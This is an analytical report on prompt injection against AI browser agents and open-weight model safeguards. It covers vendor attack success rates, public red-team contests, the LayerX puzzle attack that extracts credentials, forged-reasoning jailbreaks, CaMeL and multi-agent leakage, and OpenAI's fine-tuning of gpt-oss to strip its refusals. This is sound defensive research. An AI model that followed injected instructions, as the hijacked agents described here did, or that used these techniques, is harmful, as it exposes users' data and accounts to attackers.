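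OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch. The closure provides little evidence about prompt injection. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes it as a reshuffle in which OpenAI moved agentic browsing into a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI also directed users to a Chrome extension. Agentic browsing remained vulnerable to prompt injection after the move.

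### Claude for Chrome, from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic announced its browser agent in August 2025 as a Chrome extension, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome. The company gave access to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans, and asked for people whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive. The agent could not open financial sites, adult sites or sites with pirated content, and by default it asked the user before making a purchase, publishing anything or sharing personal data.

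Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* also gave the results of attacks on the agent, which OpenAI had not done for Atlas. The company ran 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, with the agent allowed to act without asking. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email requesting that emails be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

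Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for a general release. Before releasing the extension more widely, it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and learn how to get the percentages "much closer to zero". This is a conditional forecast like those in frontier safety frameworks, but it is looser because it has no date or threshold and states a goal rather than a commitment.

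The extension then reached more people in three steps.

| Date | Who could use it | Latest published rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% |
| December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta version | 1.4%, from November |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | 0% to 0.3%, on a harder test |

The November figure comes from a different test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic also ran that test on the extension with its original safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and the attack success rate was 10.7%. Improved safeguards lowered the rate to 2.0%, and replacing the model with Claude Opus 4.5 lowered it to 1.4%. Most of the improvement came from the safeguards, which included better classifiers that scan incoming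 web content for hidden commands and alter Claude's behaviour when they find one.

### Did the success rate decide the timing?

Anthropic wrote that these improvements had "informed our decision" to admit all Max subscribers, which is consistent with the evidence. The rate had fallen by a factor of more than seven on one test, which reasonably counts as "much closer to zero". Anthropic did not claim that the weakness was gone, and added that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk".

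The later steps fit less well. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the company opened the beta to all paying subscribers, including businesses, on December 18, only weeks after the November expansion. The notes present this change alongside new product features such as recording a workflow. The general release eight months later removed the beta label and changed how much the agent could do alone, but it did not widen access.

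Anthropic's condition may have applied to the general release, in which case the company waited for a very low rate, or to the number of people exposed, in which case it considered 1.4% good enough. Without a threshold, both readings are defensible, and outsiders can't tell whether a rate of 3% or 5% would have delayed the expansion. Commercial pressure also affected the timing. When Anthropic launched the pilot, it called browser-using AI "inevitable" and noted that other companies' agents were already appearing. It announced the November expansion together with a new model.

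The number of victims can also rise while the attack success rate falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user's agent meets one planted attack a year. With 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2%, attackers would hijack 112 agents a year. With a million users and a rate of 1.4%, they would hijack 14,000. To keep the total at 112, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A small pilot limits the damage even when the defence is poor, but much of that protection disappears if the company adds users faster than the rate falls.

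By August 2026 the old test was no longer useful. Anthropic had reported an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, a model from May, against what appears to be the same automated attacker. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the test succeeded against the three newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one that uses attacks supplied by professional red-teamers.

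It ran the new test on Opus 4.5 as well, which makes it possible to re-examine the decision of November 2025.

| Opus 4.5 in the browser | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| With the best safeguards of November 2025 | 1.4% | 16.7% |

The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the old test, but about one in twenty on the new one. If Anthropic had used the harder test in November, its improved extension would have looked worse than the pilot, whose 11.2% it had considered too high for wider release. The settings differed slightly, and attackers in late 2025 may not have had techniques this good. But attackers can improve their techniques while a product is still in use, so Anthropic's 1.4% described the risk from known techniques and was a poor forecast of the risk over the following year.

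The current safeguards do better on the new test. A probe checks whatever the agent reads for injections, and a classifier compares each action the agent is about to take with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low in severity. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the difference between their results may well be due to chance.

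Anthropic used this result to give the agent more freedom. Claude now approves actions it judges safe without asking the user, unless the user turns the feature off. The same classifier that lowered the success rate has therefore replaced many of the confirmation requests that protected users in the pilot. This may well be a good trade, since people can get bored of reviewing requests and stop paying attention. But it also makes any attack that gets past the classifier more serious, because a person is less likely to see the action before it happens.

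### What the published rates can and cannot track

The table collects results from system cards, product announcements and public contests. Rates are comparable only within one test, and each new entry in the first column marks a new test. The first row comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported that 71% of attacks were prevented without safeguards and 89% with them. The table shows the share not prevented, 29% and 11%.

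| Test | Model and date of result | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in Anthropic's system card | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 29%, or 11% with safeguards |
| Anthropic's 123 browser cases | Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 23.6%, or 11.2% with safeguards |
| Anthropic's automated browser attacker | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards |
| | Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 0% without safeguards |
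| Red-teamers' browser attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, August 2026 | 17.6%, or 16.7% with the safeguards of 2025 |
| | Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 3.8%, or 0% with current safeguards |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 3.77% |
| Public competition, published March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
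| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The newer model did better on every test that Anthropic or Gray Swan repeated, so the improvement is real. The Decoder reported the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on a benchmark designed by Gray Swan, an outside company. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some other circumstances.

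The table also contains three tests of Opus 4.5. The rate for this same model ranges from 0.5% to 17.6%, a factor of 35. Differences between tests can therefore be far larger than the progress from one model to the next. The 11.2% from August 2025 and the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 do not show that OpenAI had the safer agent, because the two companies chose different attacks.

Even in Anthropic's newest test, the rates count only attacks that the model encountered, for example by opening a malicious page. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the later models. If, hypothetically, half of all attacks reached Opus 4.5 and 90% reached Opus 5, then 8.8% of planted attacks would have worked against the older model and 3.4% against the newer one. That is a 2.6-fold improvement, compared with 4.6-fold on the published rates.

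Progress has also been uneven. In its June system card, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes researchers who found elsewhere in the same card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. They criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another.

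OpenAI's figures need care for a different reason, which is that the lowest one doesn't cover the main danger to a browser agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that "direct" prompt injection by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. By "direct", OpenAI means a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak. The main danger to a browser agent is instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material. These succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times as often as the direct attacks, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against its sister models Terra and Luna, respectively. Neither kind of test measures the chance that a particular user will lose something.

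### The public competitions

Contests open to outsiders avoid one of these problems because the developer does not choose the attacks. In the largest contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while working as agents. More than 62,000 attempts, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded.

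Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded much more often than requests typed by the user. When participants tried to extract confidential information, they succeeded in 29.8% of hidden attacks and 7.8% of direct ones. For prohibited content, the rates were 15.9% and 4.8%. Hidden attacks also succeeded more often in OpenAI's tests a year later, by a far wider margin.

The organisers also tested selected attacks repeatedly. One attempt per target produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. The 3.4% average therefore reflects many failed experiments by participants. Once someone had found a good attack, others could easily reuse it.

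*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a second competition, which focused on hidden instructions. In 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. An average participant would have needed about 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and about 12 to hijack Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

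The overall success rate was 3.2%, almost the same as in the earlier contest, but the models, scenarios and rules had all changed, so the similarity does not show that defences had stood still. The 17-fold difference between models under the same rules is more informative, because it suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal, even for a weakness that no developer has eliminated. The organisers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, but on none of the closed models. A forecaster could not have inferred the closed models' weaknesses from those attacks.

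### Demonstrated attacks, actual losses and current positions

The most serious published attack on both companies' browser agents came from the security firm LayerX. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the attack had worked on Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers. *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞* (文少, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, lists six affected products, including Anthropic's Chrome extension, and explains the method.

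The malicious page is disguised as a puzzle, styled after the video game BioShock, that awards points for wrong answers such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent accepts these rules, it becomes less cautious, and the page directs it to fetch hidden code from another page and finally to reveal the user's login credentials.

LayerX told the companies about the attack between October 2025 and January 2026 and published months later. By then OpenAI had fixed Atlas, and Perplexity had closed the report without acting on it. Anthropic had attempted a fix, but LayerX found that it did not work. Anthropic did not mention the attack when it announced the general release in August. So while Anthropic's published attack success rates were falling towards zero, its extension was open to at least one attack that LayerX had already reported to it. A test would have revealed this only if it included a similar attack.

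This was a demonstration, as were the attacks on Atlas in its first days, and demonstrations do not show how much users have lost. Neither OpenAI's December post nor Anthropic's August announcement gives the number of people harmed. Anthropic does train Claude against some attacks found by "real-world monitoring", which implies that it has seen attacks outside the laboratory. Losses may also be hard to count, because a hijacked agent can finish its assigned task and report nothing unusual. Someone whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with a web page the agent read weeks earlier.

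The two companies now have similar forecasts but rather different products. OpenAI still expects prompt injection to last for years and offers users a mode that turns off the exposed features. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target" and, in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, names it as the extension's main risk. But the company trusts its classifiers enough to let the agent act without asking at every step.

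Google has built Gemini into Chrome, the most widely used browser, but has disclosed less about prompt injection than OpenAI or Anthropic. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had published a single score, for known attacks on the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. Anthropic had reported results for four settings and, for some of them, how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. Anthropic's agent has therefore attracted headlines about its failure rates that Google's has not, which gives developers some reason not to publish such results.

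## Prompt injection and SQL injection: building for a flaw that may stay

OpenAI and Anthropic released browser agents that attackers could hijack, and kept improving the defences afterwards. A developer who expects prompt injection to last can also design an agent so that a hijacked model can do little harm. Such designs are slower and rule out some useful tasks, so whether they are worth using depends partly on how likely a complete fix is. Developers can make a first estimate of that likelihood from older software flaws.

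### A flaw that outlived its fix

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text that the database runs as part of a command. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by placing whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in an SQL command. The first line below is the command when a visitor types `Smith`, and the second is the command when an attacker types `Smith' OR 'a'='a`.

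```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith' OR 'a'='a'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the condition. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns everybody's orders.

The fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it (`customer = ?`) and sends the typed text separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it searches for a customer named `Smith' OR 'a'='a` and finds no match.

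The security researcher Jeff Forristal wrote the first public discussion of SQL injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). He published it under a pseudonym on Christmas Day 1998, in the article *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* in the hacker magazine Phrack. The database system MySQL introduced the fix five and a half years later, in June 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. Some other database systems had a similar feature earlier.

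Twenty-one years after MySQL's fix, SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. In 2023 a criminal group used it to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The thefts affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

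SQL injection is nevertheless rare in websites today, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Both statements can be true because MITRE's ranking draws on flaws reported in all kinds of software, including little-used products, while David C was writing about websites, where better default tools have spread. MITRE also counted only four SQL injection flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 flaws of a related type that lets attackers run operating-system commands.

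CISA found the same pattern in other old flaws. In its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have appeared in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that the agency blames software companies' culture and their slow adoption of known fixes.

### How long a fix takes to spread

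Memory-safety errors show how quickly a class of vulnerability can shrink when a company works to reduce it. For example, a program written in C or C++ may write 20 characters into a space reserved for 16 and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Attackers can sometimes use this to take over the program. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these errors, and Google has increasingly used them for new code in Android.

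Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The number fell by about a quarter each year. These flaws' share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and then below 20% in 2025.

Rust alone cannot explain the early part of the decline. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) shows that Google added very little Rust code to Android before 2023, by which time the flaws had already fallen by more than 60%. Other safe languages and better testing presumably helped. The evidence for Rust itself is striking but thin. Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. The historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, but people have had many more years to find flaws in that older code.

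Google also had an unusual incentive to adopt this fix. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google was determined and controlled its own code, but it still needed about five years to remove three-quarters of the flaws.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the time to a fix and the time to its adoption separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that a complete fix for prompt injection will exist in two years, and that a quarter of the agents in use would have it by then. The expected share of protected agents is 40% × 25%, or 10%. If the fix is a better-trained model, a developer that runs its own model can give it to every user at once, but if it is a different way of building agents, every company that builds them has to do the work,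 as with SQL injection.

The time to a fix is harder to estimate from history. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, so a wait of five and a half years would end in early 2028. But SQL injection is a single case, and people choose it for comparison partly because it has a fix. Adversarial examples may be a better comparison because they also exploit a trained model, and researchers have worked on them for more than ten years without finding a general fix.

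### The NCSC's argument

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages security specialists to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a job application in which the applicant has hidden the words "approve this CV", the model receives the request and the hidden text in the same form.

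Developers can mark outside text as data, try to detect attacks, or train a model to prioritize real instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He expects them to make attacks harder, but thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. He gives no percentage or date.

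He proposes instead treating the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what the model can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If a system's owners can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

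The argument is persuasive about how current models work, but it does not prove that a fix is impossible. A model that predicts the next token could learn that text from a certain source carries no authority, just as it learns that a question calls for an answer. Researchers can test whether current models have learned this.

### How models judge who is speaking

Developers already mark where each piece of text comes from by wrapping it in tags for roles such as system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning, and tool output, which includes web pages and emails. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which system instructions outrank user instructions and text from tools has the least authority.

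In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models use these tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then applied the classifier to real conversations with four open-weight models. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the classifier still rated them as 76% to 88% likely to be user text, depending on the model, because the style of the text outweighed the tag.

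They also tested the effect of style with a jailbreak, following a harmful request with a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Across six OpenAI models, this worked about 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style without changing the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

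This drop is strong evidence that style matters, but it concerns forged reasoning in a user's message, not instructions from a third party. Ye and colleagues could not run the same test on ordinary prompt injections because users have no uniform style to remove. They instead put one malicious command into 212 different wrappers, some of which labeled the text as coming from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the command as least like user text, and 70% when it scored the command as most like user text.

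These results support David C's view that tags do not create a firm boundary in present models. They also make his forecast easier to check, because if users' messages inside tool tags stopped registering as user text in a future model, that would be evidence of a real fix before attackers had spent months testing it. So far the classifiers have covered only models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

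Training on the instruction hierarchy has helped but has not solved the problem. The models in the study resisted most ordinary injections, but Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models remembering familiar attacks. They cite work in which swapping instructions between roles often left the output unchanged, and other work in which models learned to rely on the position of the text. In their own tests, system instructions registered less strongly as system instructions the later they appeared, and adding system tags made no difference.

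*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, gives a more favourable result for training. Of three defences in one set of tests, only Meta's specially trained model, MetaSecAlign, measurably reduced successful attacks. However, Nasr's group had beaten the same defence in 96% of cases with adaptive attacks. A developer can therefore reasonably forecast that training will keep lowering the success rate of known attacks, but has much less reason to forecast that it will reliably stop new ones.

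### CaMeL and one email task

Some developers put the boundary outside the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's new address in yesterday's email and ask him to meet at 3pm. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, here adapted from an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

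```
emails  = read_inbox("yesterday")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's new email address", emails)
send_email(address, "Can we meet at 3pm?")
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the emails, which are never passed to the planning model. The second gives them to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer in the required form, here an email address. The third sends the message.

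If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the reading model may well treat it as a command, but the model cannot send anything. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and nothing in the emails can add one.

The attacker can still lie about the address. An email that reads "Bob has moved to eve@example.com" could lead the reading model to return Eve's address, and the program would send her the message. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. It checks these labels against rules written in advance before each action. One rule could forbid sending email to an address that came from an untrusted message.

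That rule would also block the message if the address really were Bob's, because both addresses came from the same untrusted source. The developer could have the user confirm the address, or could allow only addresses from a trusted contact list. Either way, the agent would now need help to do exactly what the user asked.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee precisely. The agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, however cleverly the attacker words the injection. This is "solved" in the fifth sense, security proved under stated assumptions.

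The guarantee does not prevent some attacks. Outside text can still decide which branch of a plan the agent follows. If the user says to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a false date can trigger the payment. An attacker can also distort a summary that the user reads and believes. The protection against misuse of data depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a form of Python with some features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information.

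CaMeL also makes agents less capable. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, without any attacks. It completed 49. Its rules blocked at least 17 of the rest, even though no attacker was present. In another 22, the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model might reduce that number.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 professional multi-agent tasks. With CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests the loss will shrink as models get better at writing plans.

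*AttriGuard* (2026) and *ActGuard* (2026) each propose a rival defence and measure the other drawbacks. *AttriGuard* uses the AgentDojo benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *ActGuard* uses AgentDyn with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Measure | Without a defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, AgentDojo | 11 seconds | 165 seconds |
| Input tokens per task, AgentDojo | 11,924 | 126,572 |
| Time per task, AgentDyn | 54 seconds | 212 seconds |
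| Attack success rate, AgentDyn | 51% | 0% |
| Task success score, AgentDyn | 35 | 0 |

The last two rows show that attack success rate alone is not enough to judge a defence, because an agent that completes no tasks is easy to protect. The figures come from researchers proposing a rival defence, who had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so they may overstate how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Still, CaMeL succeeded on AgentDojo and scored zero on AgentDyn, which suggests that its usefulness depends heavily on the kind of task.

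### Agents that give orders to other agents

A security guarantee for one agent can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. One agent read the database, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The database also contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

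The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinator then wrote the third agent an order of the form "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary, which contained the hidden instruction. The third agent treated the whole order as a trusted request from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

This repeats the mistake behind SQL injection, joining a command and untrusted text into one string. The remedy is also similar. In the new version, multi-CaMeL, an agent sends its order separately from the untrusted data, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the order. The researchers tested all three arrangements with 949 attacks on each of five models.

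| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last two rows, CaMeL had little or nothing left to prevent, and it lowers strong models' task success by 13.4 points elsewhere. A manager could still have reason to keep it, because its value for a strong model lies mostly in stopping attacks that nobody has invented yet. The attacks in these rows were recorded, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may not hold against attacks designed for that model.

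Other designs from 2026 are meant to keep the security with fewer drawbacks. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent starts, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a test designed around such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses an isolated planner only to list the actions that the user's request justifies, then compares the agent's actual actions with that list. On one benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero, with false alarms in 1.49% of cases. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which enforces its rules in the operating system, where the agent's actions are visible no matter how the attacker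 words the injection. CaMeL came close to Argus on security but completed considerably fewer tasks.

The results are less encouraging for agents that type commands directly into a computer. *INFUSE* reports that a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The test did not include the full system, so it is weak evidence against CaMeL itself, but it suggests that developers who copy only part of the design may get little of its protection.

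### Limits on combining abilities

A simpler approach is to avoid giving one agent every ability an attacker needs. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

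Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The third property is broader than in Willison's version, because it includes actions such as deleting files or buying something. An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with an assistant that manages a user's inbox.

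| Properties kept | Restriction on the email assistant |
|---|---|
| B and C | It reads messages only from trusted senders |
| A and C | It works without real private data, for example in a test environment |
| A and B | It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft |

The rule includes an implied forecast that no reliable defence will exist for now, and a condition for dropping the rule if one appears. Its advantage is that a developer can check compliance before release without estimating an attack success rate. An agent may also change its properties during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

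An agent that complies with the rule can still do harm. One with properties A and C has no secrets to leak, but an attacker could still use it to send spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover such lesser harms, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. David C describes a stricter principle, under which a model that reads someone's text gets only the privileges that person would have, so an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could.

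Large developers now give their customers similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to limit what an agent can do, because a valid login shows that the agent may enter a system but not what it may do there.

### Useful tasks that these designs rule out

CaMeL works poorly when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do. A user may want an agent to carry out whatever an accountant's email requests, follow an installation guide, or navigate an unfamiliar website. In each case the instructions are in the outside text, and CaMeL is designed to stop outside text from adding steps. The user can list the possible steps in advance, but may then find it quicker to do the job themselves.

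The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks to get reasonable results. A company can write them once for its own tools, but nobody can write them for every page on the web.

The Rule of Two excludes a different group of products. An assistant that uses the user's private files to answer strangers' emails overnight has all three properties, and nobody is awake to approve its actions. The same is true of a travel agent that compares prices on the web and buys the cheapest flight without asking. A browser agent working in the user's logged-in accounts also has all three properties. OpenAI's logged-out mode keeps most private data out of the agent's reach. Anthropic increasingly relies on a classifier to approve actions, which satisfies the rule only if the classifier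 counts as a reliable check.

Meta accepts that some of the uses people want most, such as background agents, will not fit the rule easily. It is studying whether other AI systems could give approval in place of a person. If those systems also read the attacker's text, the same injection could work on them, and the product's safety would again depend on a model's resistance to it.

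## Open-weight models judged as if their safeguards will be removed

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control or repair the copies. It can no longer limit what a hijacked model does or change a design that fails, as a company can when it runs an agent on its own computers.

A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to last as long as anyone wants to use the copies. If attackers find a way to defeat a certain kind of safeguard once every two years on average, such a safeguard has a 61% chance of surviving one year (e^(−0.5)) and an 8% chance of surviving five (e^(−2.5)). A developer can patch a model it hosts after each defeat, but it can't patch copies that others have downloaded, so the first defeat of their safeguards is permanent.

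### The delays before gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the planned June release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On July 11, a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time for safety testing. He explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, also said that the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

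OpenAI released the models on August 5, about three weeks after the cancelled date. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end AI chip. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI therefore assumed the refusals would fail and asked what capabilities an attacker would then have, rather than trying to forecast how long the refusals would last.

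### Building the attacker's version first

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI answered that question. The researchers fine-tuned the finished gpt-oss-120b (trained it further) to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker had technical expertise, harmful training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

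The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web better and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the human experts. Testing only the released model would have missed that ability. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

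For hacking, Wallace and his colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The training barely helped, and the small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches too early.

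OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On the four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was also worse at hacking.

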